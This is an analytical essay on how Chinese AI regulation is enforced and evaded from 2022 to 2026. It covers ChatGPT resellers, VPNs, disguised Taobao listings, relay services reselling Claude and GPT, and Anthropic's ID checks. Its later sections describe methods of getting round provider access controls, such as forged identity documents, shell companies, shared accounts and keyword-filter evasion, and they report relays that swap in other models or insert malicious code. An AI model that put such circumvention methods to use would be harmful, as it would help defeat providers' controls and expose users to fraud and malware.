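# How Chinese AI rules are circumvented, and what this means for governance that depends on enforcement

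## What the rules require and what it means to call them permeable

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through separate regulations for particular uses, such as recommendation feeds, face-swapping and chatbots, rather than through a single law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, drafted most of these regulations. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) calls China the first country to adopt detailed, binding rules for common applications of AI.

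People in China can still use many services that these rules forbid. Foreign chatbots have users in the country, apps appear without the required review, and products that regulators take down return under other names. The implications for AI governance depend on what the rules require, because some of what looks like evasion is lawful.

### Three regulations

The oldest of the regulations took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video in a feed, ranks search results or assigns orders to delivery riders. Sheehan traces it to officials' alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm decided which stories each reader saw, a choice the Communist Party was used to making. The heavier duties therefore fall on services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", a phrase that recurs in the later rules. *Internet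 Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, requires the provider of such a service to file its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, and then to display a filing number. A company could therefore launch a service before filing.

Rules on synthetic media followed on 10 January 2023. They use the official term "deep synthesis", which Chinese technology companies had promoted as a milder name than "deepfakes", and cover text, sound, images and video that AI generates or alters. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, require providers to verify users' identities, for instance by phone number or identity card. Providers must also review what users put in and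 what comes out, and label material that could mislead the public. App stores must check whether an app has completed its security assessment and filings, and refuse or delist it if it has broken the rules.

The most important regulation for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). An engineering firm that runs an unapproved model for its own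 staff therefore has no duty under the measures to register it, while a two-person start-up that offers the same model to the public almost certainly does. The definition of a provider also includes anyone who sells access through a programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another, so having no app or website of its own does not exempt a business.

The CAC's draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The Library of Congress (2023) noted that the final text limits this requirement to services with public-opinion attributes or a capacity for social mobilization. This change narrows the requirement less than it appears to, because officials treat ordinary chatbots and image generators as covered.

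A separate article covers services run from abroad. If one does not comply with Chinese law, the CAC notifies other agencies, which take "technical measures" against it. In practice this means the Great Firewall, which blocks access to foreign websites and services from mainland China. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for company lawyers, lists several later additions, including labelling rules in force since September 2025 and rules on companion chatbots in force since July 2026.

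### What registration involves

Officials built a second, much harder procedure for generative AI, although the 2023 measures as written only extend the 2022 filing procedure to it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes this second procedure best. It draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

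A company typically begins with the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its product is generative and meant for the public, it then goes through a further review, for which it submits a safety self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, and officials (or contractors, according to some of the lawyers) question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but it can repeat this process for a long time. The lawyers contradicted one another on several details, including whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing.

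A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out what a developer's own tests should contain and lists 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to infringement of copyright. According to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a developer needs at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The keywords need only cover political content and discrimination. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* found the same emphasis in the 2024 draft and concluded that political censorship was the draft's bottom line. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, and developers run the tests themselves, so they could fake the documents. But NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices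 often demand better scores than the standard does.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their assessments with a local CAC office. Sheehan argued that regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For consumer chatbots, the interviews support Sheehan's reading, because officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline.

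Products built on a model that has already passed review need only register with the local office. By the end of October 2026, 955 products had done so and 1,245 services had a full filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Both must show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A missing number is one of the few signs of an unregistered product that an ordinary user can check. From here on, "registration" means both the review and listing that a public generative AI service needs before launch and the lighter local procedure for products built on a listed model.

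### Who enforces the rules, and with what

The CAC and its local offices lead enforcement, and other agencies act within their own fields. The police pursue AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences. The market regulator goes after businesses that exploit the names of well-known AI products, and the industry ministry helps write technical standards. The CAC also runs time-limited enforcement campaigns with announced targets and published removal counts. One of these began in April 2026.

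Private companies do much of the daily policing. An app store is a control point, meaning that officials can apply a rule to many actors by supervising only a few. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that during the 2026 campaign the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo app stores tightened their vetting of developers and rechecked apps they already carried. Social media platforms search for cloned voices and manipulated faces, and chatbot companies screen their own training data and output.

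Where no other law sets a punishment, the Interim Measures start with light penalties: warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, officials suspend the service. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars) for a provider that fails to file and then refuses to correct this, or whose case is serious. General cybersecurity and data laws also apply, and crimes are referred to the police. A company with a brand and an office will usually fear suspension or delisting far more than a fine of this size, while an anonymous operator who can quickly open another site has less reason to fear any of these penalties.

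### Permeability and its look-alikes

Permeability is the degree to which people can still obtain a banned or unapproved service in practice. It is measured by the price users pay, the effort it takes, the delay before a removed service returns, and the number of people who use it. A banned chatbot that anyone can open from a search result and one that a few hundred engineers reach at ten times the normal price are both obtainable, but only the first would suggest that the ban has collapsed.

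Reports of forbidden AI in China often run together four situations that have different causes and different remedies.

- **Evasion.** A rule binds someone, who breaks it and tries to avoid the consequences. A firm that offers an unregistered chatbot to the public, and renames it after each removal, is evading the rules.
- **Official tolerance.** The authorities know of the breach, could stop it, and leave it alone.
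- **A gap in scope.** No rule applies. The engineering firm with its in-house model is in this position, and so is a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home.
- **Breach of a foreign company's terms.** OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. This is geoblocking, a provider's own refusal to serve users in certain countries, and a person in Shanghai who gets round it breaks an American company's conditions of use. The CAC has no duty to enforce those conditions, so the breach is no evidence of what Chinese regulators can or cannot do.

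Tolerance is the hardest of these to establish, because from outside it looks the same as incapacity. Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, a study of how people in China get past internet censorship, suspect that tolerance explains part of the black market in access to foreign websites, because the state might not think it worthwhile to close down every seller even if it could. One test is whether supply disappears within days when officials have a special reason to care. If it does, they had the capacity all along. Tolerance also differs from permission. The government approves certain tools that let foreign businesses reach blocked sites, and a company that uses one is obeying the law.

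A model that the rules don't cover is easy to mistake for one that evades them, because the CAC publishes only the names of registered services. A model missing from the list may be awaiting registration, or its makers may never have meant to release it. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 domestic models in May 2024, of which only about 45 percent had registered. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, and Bit Wise points out that some of those institutions may never have planned a public service.

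One purchase can involve several of the four at once. Suppose a small business in Hangzhou resells access to an American chatbot. The business breaks Chinese rules by offering generative AI to the public without registration, and it is probably breaking the American company's terms too. Its customer hasn't broken the registration rule, which binds only providers, but Chinese rules on access to foreign networks may apply. If the local police know about the business and do nothing, tolerance is also involved. A journalist who buys from this reseller has shown that the service is obtainable, but not why.

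### Censorship by friction

A system of control can work even if it leaks. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, made the best-known argument for this in *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet. Roberts distinguished three ways in which censorship works: fear of punishment, friction, and flooding, which means burying unwelcome information under other material. Friction, the most important here, means that information takes more time or money to reach but remains accessible. Most people have only a mild interest in any forbidden page, so a slow connection or an extra step is enough to send them elsewhere. A government that relies on friction therefore doesn't have to block every route or punish millions of people. A determined minority still gets through, which the state can tolerate as long as it remains a minority.

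Batke and Edelson's findings fit this account fairly well. Estimates from 2015 and 2018 put the share of Chinese internet users who got round the Great Firewall at about 30 percent. Beijing began a crackdown in 2017, and an estimate from 2022 was closer to 3 percent. These figures deserve caution, since many such estimates rest on small samples or unexplained methods. But one foreign provider of circumvention software also had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and under half a million two years later. The main obstacles seem to be the trouble of finding a seller and the lack of any pressing need for one. One user described trying to move a family chat to a foreign messaging app, but the parents lost interest because everyone else they knew was on WeChat. Severe punishment is very rare and hard to predict, and price can't be the main obstacle, because black-market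 access costs between 15 and 188 yuan a month (about 2 to 26 dollars).

Friction may not work as well on AI. The theory is strongest for people who do not know what they are missing, or do not much mind. A programmer who wants a better coding model knows what is missing and may earn more by having it, so an extra fee or an hour's trouble is a weak deterrent. Someone who wants help with a school essay can choose from a dozen registered Chinese chatbots and has little reason to look further. Some users will therefore probably circumvent the same rule often, and others hardly at all.

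### Three claims of different strength

"Chinese AI rules are permeable" can mean at least three things:

1. Some evasion occurs.
2. Services that regulators remove soon return.
3. The rules fail to change what most people use.

A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that some evasion occurs. Each case needs a particular service, a rule that binds its provider, and proof that people could obtain the service while the rule was in force. The CAC occasionally publishes cases of its own. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) records ten from September 2025, one of which concerned the security assessment for synthetic media. Not much follows from the occurrence of some evasion alone, since people evade almost every rule everywhere.

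Testing the claim that removed services soon return requires tracking them over time. Researchers have to choose a set of removed products before they know which ones return, record when each was removed, and check at intervals whether the same product or operator has reappeared, under what name and at what price. A sample drawn from press reports will exaggerate the rate of return, because only the chatbots that come back make the news.

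The strongest claim requires data on how many people rely on registered services and how many on forbidden ones, and some idea of what they would have chosen without the rules. The strongest claim can be false even when the weakest is plainly true. China has more than a billion internet users. If 3 percent of them get round the Great Firewall, that is over 30 million people, but the other 97 percent still see the internet that the state has arranged for them.

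Official removal counts, the figures that appear most often in the news, do not establish any of the three. Wang (2026), in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, reported in July that the first phase of the 2026 campaign had removed more than 14,000 AI products and over six million pieces of content, and closed more than 26,000 accounts. In September Xinhua gave totals of 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts, and 2,400 websites and apps. The content figure is lower in September than in July, so the two reports cannot be using the same running total, and Xinhua does not state what period its numbers cover. The campaign's targets included unregistered models, poor labelling and poisoned training data, so the totals do not show how many of the products had evaded registration, or whether their makers had tried to evade anything.

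Even with better categories, it would be hard to judge permeability from removal counts, because they measure how many products were taken down over a period, whereas permeability depends largely on how many are still live at a given moment. Removing 14,000 products would be close to complete success if there had been 15,000 and the removed ones stayed down, but it would mean very little if there had been a million, or if most of those removed were back within a week. The count also rises both when there are more offenders and when inspectors work harder, and it gives a website with twenty visitors the same weight as one with twenty million.

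## ChatGPT, its imitators and its resellers, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but never offered it in mainland China or Hong Kong. It refused Chinese and Hong Kong phone numbers at sign-up, and Time reported its explanation that "conditions in certain countries make it difficult or impossible" to operate there. People who could get a foreign number signed up anyway. Within about a week the chatbot was a hit among tech-savvy Chinese users, according to *OpenAI's latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* (Jiang). Chinese authorities also blocked the website, according to The World of Chinese (2023). Users in mainland China therefore had to get around both the American company's geoblocking and the Great Firewall.

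### The first crackdown

Most people had neither a foreign phone number nor a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a server abroad. Sellers soon offered access without either. *Chinese Firms Tap ChatGPT's Popularity With Copycat Versions* (Lv and Ge, 2023) reported on 10 February 2023 that accounts labelled "ChatGPT" were springing up on Tencent's messaging app WeChat, and that some charged for their services. Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* reported that dozens of mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, also claimed to offer the chatbot. Some of these products were wrapper apps, which have their own name and interface but pass requests to someone else's model. Others used only the name, and customers would have struggled to tell the difference.

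Later that month Nikkei Asia, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's fintech affiliate, not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms. ThePrint, which carried the story, linked the order to alarm in Beijing over the chatbot's uncensored answers. The state newspaper China Daily had just warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation. Freedom House's country report also recorded the order, along with a demand that firms tell the authorities about any chatbots of their own.

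The South China Morning Post checked WeChat accounts that had been relaying ChatGPT to mainland users and found that four had stopped. One had removed the button that activated the chatbot. Another carried a notice of suspension for "violating relevant laws and regulations", and the other two displayed messages that the service had become unavailable, with no reason given.

All this happened months before the Interim Measures existed. Officials could act quickly because Tencent controlled the platform where these services found their customers, and it had far more to lose than any of the sellers. But the trade also moved quickly, and by May people were selling ChatGPT accounts on Xianyu, a second-hand shopping platform, while others were buying foreign SIM cards, according to The World of Chinese. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading app store also removed nearly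 100 ChatGPT-related apps at the end of July.

The Great Firewall blocked sites more unevenly. Rest of World (2024) found that blocking increased around the dates of China's generative AI regulations. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center told the magazine that the sites with the most traffic are blocked first, and that censors then find smaller ones and block them in batches. He thinks a batch usually points to a decision by CAC officials, while some of the routine blocking is automatic. A little-known site that passed questions to ChatGPT could therefore stay reachable for some time after ChatGPT itself was blocked.

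### The Chongqing penalties of 2024

From August 2023, the CAC could apply the Interim Measures' registration requirement directly to resellers, because the requirement held no matter whose model produced the answers. In July 2024, the CAC's Chongqing office named some of the operators it had penalised in the first half of that year.

One was the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites and had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned its representatives and told them to disable access immediately, according to a South China Morning Post report reprinted by the Chiang Rai Times. The other three were an AI writing platform, a gaming site and an online legal-services provider. Their reported offence was failing to screen out illegal content produced by undisclosed generative AI services.

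MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) also counts four providers, but reports that three were penalised for illegally offering generative AI and one for spreading illegal content. On MLex's count, the Chongqing office was mainly enforcing registration, while on the other count, three of the four cases were ordinary censorship cases involving AI-written text. Both versions could be partly right, since a website that builds in an unregistered model and doesn't check its output can break both rules.

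The operators received "administrative punishment", a category that can include fines, closure of a business and detention. The only specific consequence that Tech Edition and the Chiang Rai Times report is the order to the Nanchuan studio to switch ChatGPT off. Neither outlet gives the amount of any fine or names a business that had to close, although Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland* lists the possible penalties in a way that suggests the operators faced all of them.

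In February 2026 the market regulator announced a fine of 62,692.70 yuan (about 9,000 dollars) for Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology, which had sold AI conversations on WeChat as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. The offence was misleading customers, under the law on unfair competition. A reseller that described itself as unofficial would not have committed that offence, though it would still have needed registration.

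### OpenAI's own cut-off

While the CAC was pursuing resellers, OpenAI began to enforce its own restrictions more strictly. In June 2024 it warned developers in China that it would block their access to its application programming interface (API). The block took effect on 9 July and covered every country OpenAI did not support, including Iran, Russia and North Korea, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

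OpenAI had become more willing to enforce its existing policy. It had previously blocked some requests sent through VPNs, but according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, it had enforced the limits lightly and appeared to serve many customers in unsupported countries. Part of the earlier access from China had therefore depended on OpenAI's leniency as well as on gaps in Chinese enforcement.

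On the first full day of the block, seven developers in cities including Guangzhou, Chengdu and Dalian told the South China Morning Post that they were still using OpenAI's models through VPNs and third-party services that had kept their access. The newspaper's own test of a Chinese VPN service that advertised ChatGPT access also succeeded (Jiang, *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*).

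Accounts from seven people on one day can show that some users got around the block, but not how many. Developers who had given up would have had less to tell a reporter, and OpenAI could have closed some of the routes a week later. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that some developers planned to use Chinese models, and that Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu had posted notices inviting OpenAI's customers to switch. The cut-off may well have moved many ordinary business users to domestic models while the most determined programmers stayed with OpenAI. At least some access lasted much longer. In a later report on misuse, OpenAI described banning a user who was possibly connecting from China by VPN and wanted help with promotional material for a social media monitoring tool.

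### What individual users risked

The seven developers spoke anonymously because the legality of using foreign AI and VPNs was unclear. Chinese rules generally require businesses and foreign nationals who need an international connection to use state-approved channels, and the authorities can still block unauthorised VPNs. Police can punish people for connecting through one even if they have posted nothing.

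NTD's *Chinese Article Warns VPN Use Alone Can Trigger Punishment* (2026) summarises a WeChat article that collected cases of people punished for using VPNs. NTD is strongly hostile to the Communist Party, but the WeChat article drew on publicly reported penalties. In one case, police in Ningde, Fujian province, penalised a resident in 2024 for browsing foreign websites through a VPN in 2020. Some lawyers questioned the penalty, because officials generally cannot punish an administrative offence that has gone undiscovered for more than two years. Other users received fines merely for setting up an unauthorised connection.

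None of the cases that NTD describes was about using a chatbot. When police did act against people who had used AI, it was over what those people had published. In May 2023 police in Gansu province arrested a man surnamed Hong, who had used ChatGPT to write a false report that a train crash had killed nine construction workers. Fortune (2023) called the arrest one of the first enforcement actions under the new rules on synthetic media. In 2024 police in Changsha detained another man for three days over an AI-generated notice that offered rewards for wanted people. Someone who quietly used ChatGPT to correct code ran a much smaller risk, which fits Batke and Edelson's finding that severe punishment for getting past the Great Firewall is rare and hard to predict. There was still some risk, and a service that needed no VPN could charge for reducing it.

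### Microsoft's cloud

Companies had a safer option in Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft kept serving customers in China after 9 July. Three customers told The Information that their access was uninterrupted, and Microsoft China encouraged developers on its official WeChat account to move to Azure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI may not be available in China*.

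OpenAI's block applied only to its own API, and Microsoft decided for itself whom to serve. No American law had closed the route either, although TechRadar mentions a bill that might have done so. In China, a company that used a GPT model only for its own work fell under the Interim Measures' exemption for services not offered to the public. Pekingnology pointed out that the CAC's draft lacked this exemption, and its addition created business opportunities for such services.

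The exemption applies only to registration. A company also has to comply with the rules on foreign connections and data, and some customers may have relied on official tolerance in those areas. Still, Microsoft was advertising the service on WeChat, where regulators had stopped ChatGPT resellers within weeks in 2023. Regulators could have done the same to Azure if they had objected strongly to it.

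Accounts differ on where the models ran. TechRadar places them in Azure China, which Microsoft operates with the local company 21Vianet. Qian writes in the ChinaTalk article *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that Azure served corporate clients from data centres outside the country. If Qian is right, these companies were customers of a foreign service and their requests left China, so the rules on cross-border connections and data would have mattered more to them.

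### Taobao in 2025

Ordinary consumers could not easily become Azure clients, but they could buy access to American models on Taobao, China's largest e-commerce platform. Qian, who surveyed the listings in the spring of 2025, found that the Chinese government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT. The Great Firewall blocked Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and both companies restricted access in China, but no formal ban named either model. This made little legal difference to resellers, since offering any unregistered chatbot to the public breaks the Interim Measures.

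The ban made ChatGPT harder to find but did not take it off the market. Shoppers could find Claude and Gemini by searching for their names, while ChatGPT sellers had to disguise their listings. In March 2025 some sellers advertised books about ChatGPT at a token price and completed the real sale in a private chat. By late April Taobao's keyword filter was catching these listings, and the sellers had switched to vaguer descriptions.

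Prices varied with the kind of access. A month of Claude's paid plan on an official account cost 199 yuan (27 dollars), compared with Anthropic's own price of 20 dollars. An account on a mirror site, which needed no VPN, cost 65 yuan (9 dollars). Resold API access was typically 70 to 90 percent cheaper than the official rate, partly because sellers exploited free trial credit and educational discounts. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) covers the relay trade that later developed from this resale. Although a ban would normally be expected to raise prices, buyers who got these discounts received an inferior product. Several customers might share one account, and some sellers passed off Chinese models as American ones. Buyers repeatedly mentioned stability and safety in their reviews.

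Demand was still substantial. The most popular Claude seller had more than 50,000 transactions, and many reviewers appeared to be computing students. Qian argues that the trade survived because the state did not regard foreign chatbots as a serious threat, Taobao had little reason to act unless pushed, and Chinese alternatives frustrated some users. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese model at the time, was often overloaded and refused any question containing "CCP".

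The evidence for frustrated demand is good, but Qian infers the state's indifference mainly from the market's existence, and the market could also have existed if the state was trying and failing to close it. The events of February 2023 support Qian's reading because they showed how fast a platform could act under orders. But officials were not wholly indifferent. During a campaign against AI misuse, Tencent appears to have removed videos that explained how to reach ChatGPT, according to the China Media Project.

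### Old sellers and new ones

Qian found that many of the sellers on Taobao were experienced agents who had previously topped up game accounts or helped customers get round regional restrictions. One shop had been open for 14 years and sold antivirus software alongside Gemini. Another, open for seven, sold only Claude, in listings disguised as jewellery. Shops like these could stay open through a crackdown because the filter removed only their listings. Qian did not follow individual shops through the change of April 2025, so the sellers who appeared under vaguer names may be the same ones who had stopped offering "books", or they may be competitors who replaced them.

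It is less clear what happened to the WeChat accounts from 2023. At least one operator survived the first crackdown, having only removed a button, but the South China Morning Post checked on just one day. Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China* reports that the market regulator later fined different companies for a fake ChatGPT service and a fake DeepSeek service, one in Shanghai and one in Hangzhou. This looks more like new operators replacing old ones than old ones returning, though two companies are a very small sample.

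Regulators in another district of Chongqing penalised a different AI website in December 2025 after its chat function generated prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). The report does not connect the site to the operators punished in 2024. The Nanchuan studio would have been the best test of whether removed services come back, because officials had named it and knew it ran more than ten websites. Neither press account of its punishment mentions whether anyone checked those sites again.

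## Relay services that resell Claude and GPT

Reselling API access, which Qian found on Taobao in 2025, has since grown into a trade of its own. A relay service (中转站, "transfer station") receives a customer's request, forwards it to a foreign model from a server outside China, and passes the answer back. It uses accounts that it controls, so Anthropic or OpenAI sees the relay and not the customer. The customer needs no VPN or foreign bank card and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Advertisements for "pure-blood Claude" were widespread on Chinese short-video platforms in 2026, according to China News Weekly's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), whose reporter interviewed three relay operators under assumed names.

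Many of the buyers write software. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to domestic models for generating code. Friction is least likely to deter these users.

### Suppliers, operators and buyers

In a second ChinaTalk article, from May 2026, Qian describes a supply chain that almost nobody runs from end to end. Suppliers gather accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers and payment cards that sign-up requires. Operators buy from them, spread customers' requests over many accounts, and replace any that the American companies close. The customers are individual programmers, university researchers, companies using the models internally, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell on Taobao. When Anthropic closes an operator's accounts, the supplier still has more to sell. In a ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI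 정가 10%에 판매*, 안 (2026) mentions businesses whose only service is replacing blocked accounts within 24 hours.

One operator interviewed by China News Weekly estimated that opening a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about 280 to 700 dollars). The cost is low because ready-made software handles most of the setup. The magazine also retells the story of a factory worker who built a relay from tutorials and was soon taking in 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day in customer deposits.

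Some operators may be much larger. In a threat report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax, a leading Chinese model developer, had run a relay through a separate company that hid its connection to MiniMax. As 안 describes the allegation, the relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's own. 안 discloses a business tie to MiniMax, which would give 안 a reason to play down the allegation.

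### Why relays break two sets of rules

Relays are unlawful, but their technology also has lawful uses. OpenRouter, an American company, uses it to offer hundreds of models through a single interface, with the developers' agreement, and takes 5 percent of each payment. Chinese aggregators do the same with domestic models, and the founder of one told China News Weekly that it had official authorisation for all of its roughly 300 models.

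A relay that sells Claude or GPT to the Chinese public needs registration but cannot get even the lighter local kind, because neither model has passed the CAC's review. Shao Shiwei, who heads the criminal department of the Mankun law firm in Shanghai, told China News Weekly that an aggregator can comply if it holds an internet business licence and signs agency agreements with Chinese developers. Shao sees no fully compliant way to sell access to foreign models at present, however an operator packages the service.

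Relays also break the American companies' terms, which Chinese regulators have no duty to enforce. But Shao notes that Chinese criminal law may give some protection to a foreign platform's technical barriers. An operator who defeats them could be guilty of intruding into a computer system or of supplying tools for intrusion. For a mid-sized relay, with 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars) in monthly turnover and more than 10,000 users, Shao expects a sentence of three to seven years. That is a far heavier penalty than any in the Interim Measures. Chinese police could therefore end up protecting Anthropic's geoblocking unintentionally.

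One of the operators, whom the magazine calls Mo Li, has shared a single account among dozens of people in a day and considers this legal. In Mo Li's opinion, only the methods of fraudulent operators break the law, such as mass registration with other people's phone numbers or the use of stolen card details. Mo Li may be right about the criminal law, but the registration requirement applies to honest and dishonest resellers alike.

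### A tenth of the official price

AI companies charge for API access by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. Qian found that relays usually charged 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost 1 dollar, about a seventh of the price, and that some charged only 10 percent. China News Weekly found advertisements at 7 percent of the official price, and Mo Li had seen 3 percent. In Mo Li's experience, access sold for less than 10 percent generally comes from fraud.

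Free trial credit, shared accounts and substituted models explain part of the discount, as they did on Taobao in 2025. Some operators may also sell their customers' conversations, which are useful for training other models, especially when they contain working code. In May, Qian's only sources for this were Chinese developers, and Qian called it unverified. Four months later, according to 안, Anthropic's threat report alleged that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought conversations with Claude from a data vendor, and that the conversations came from people who had used relays. The allegation covers one buyer, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter, so it doesn't establish how common such sales are.

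To measure model substitution more directly, a team at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany identified 17 relays that appear in 187 academic papers, and compared relays' answers with those from the official services. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service and 37.00 percent through a relay. Relays trailed by more than 40 percentage points on legal reasoning, and around 46 percent of the team's identity checks on models failed.

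A gap of 47 points is much too large to be noise, and the most likely explanation is that another model was answering. But the 17 relays came from academic papers, so we can't infer from them what share of all relay customers receive the wrong model. There is little reason to think the wider market is better, since scholars who name a service in a paper presumably trusted it, and few of them would have picked the cheapest one advertised on a video app.

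Substitution also makes it harder to judge how permeable the restrictions are. Because relay sales include customers who pay for Claude and unknowingly get a Chinese model, sales figures overstate how much access people in China have to American models. Nobody has measured the size of this overstatement across the market.

A second team tested more than 400 relays for malicious behaviour. One member, Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had used relays for convenience and noticed that some returned error messages and data formats that did not match the official service. Liu told China News Weekly that nine of the relays tested inserted malicious code into their responses, and one broke into a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to the researchers. The group also found 99 exposed login credentials and 401 sessions in which an AI agent was running without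 effective security controls.

Nine in 400 is about 2 percent, but the risk adds up because relays close often and customers have to keep finding new ones. Someone who picked ten at random from a market with that rate would have roughly a one in five chance of getting at least one that inserts malicious code. The danger is greater with coding agents than with chatbots, because an agent may run the code before anyone has read it.

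### Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks

Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in trying to keep Chinese users out. Sign-up already required a suitable phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address, but a Chinese group could still buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever that business operates. It justifies the rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) by arguing that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

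Large Chinese companies found other ways to access Claude or kept using the ones they had. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said that Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and reports that Anthropic was stepping up detection in July 2026. The companies broke Anthropic's rules, but they probably had no duty to register Claude in China if they used it only for their own work.

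In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring selected users to prove their identity with a government-issued photo ID and a live picture of themselves. The Information spoke to a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week the policy began. The co-founder could not tell whether the new check was the cause, and by the weekend had switched to Codex, the equivalent tool from another American company, OpenAI. OpenAI also bans customers in China but did not require identification.

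Relays have also adapted. Qian reports that account suppliers can forge documents with AI or send agents to poorer countries to recruit people who will pass the check in person. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that others have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud division. These methods cost money and should push prices up. The check may also bring relays new customers, because a programmer in Hangzhou who can fake a billing address but can't pass a face check has good reason to use a relay. Anthropic then knows less about who is using its model, which makes misuse harder to monitor.

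### The Shanghai arrest and the June warning

Chinese police had arrested a relay operator before the government publicly warned about the trade. In May 2026 an operator in Shanghai known as Guapi posted a closure notice on an online technology forum. Police had held Guapi for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models before granting bail. Guapi had handed over the illicit proceeds, still owed a fine, expected to be convicted and could not afford to refund customers.

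The reported offence concerned how Guapi obtained the models. Nobody seems to have relied on the registration rule, although it would have covered the business. The arrest still frightened other operators. One, whom China News Weekly calls Tang Ke, saw competitors hurriedly close relays that had been running for months. A supplier then told Tang that it would deal only with resellers that held an internet business licence. Such a licence requires a registered company with at least 1 million yuan (about 140,000 dollars) in capital, which would exclude sellers such as the factory worker with a website. Tang began building a new platform with officially authorised models, and expected it to be more expensive but more stable.

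On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning on WeChat. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, describes a ministry worried about data leaks in a thriving grey market. The full text, which the state portal China.com.cn reprinted as *“AI中转站”风险不容小觑 国家安全部发布提示* (2026), is milder than that suggests. It lists four risks:

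- Relays may keep customers' data without proper encryption, or sell it.
- They may pass off a weak model as a strong one.
- They may plant malicious code and take control of a customer's device.
- They may send personal data, business secrets or even state secrets abroad without the required security assessment.

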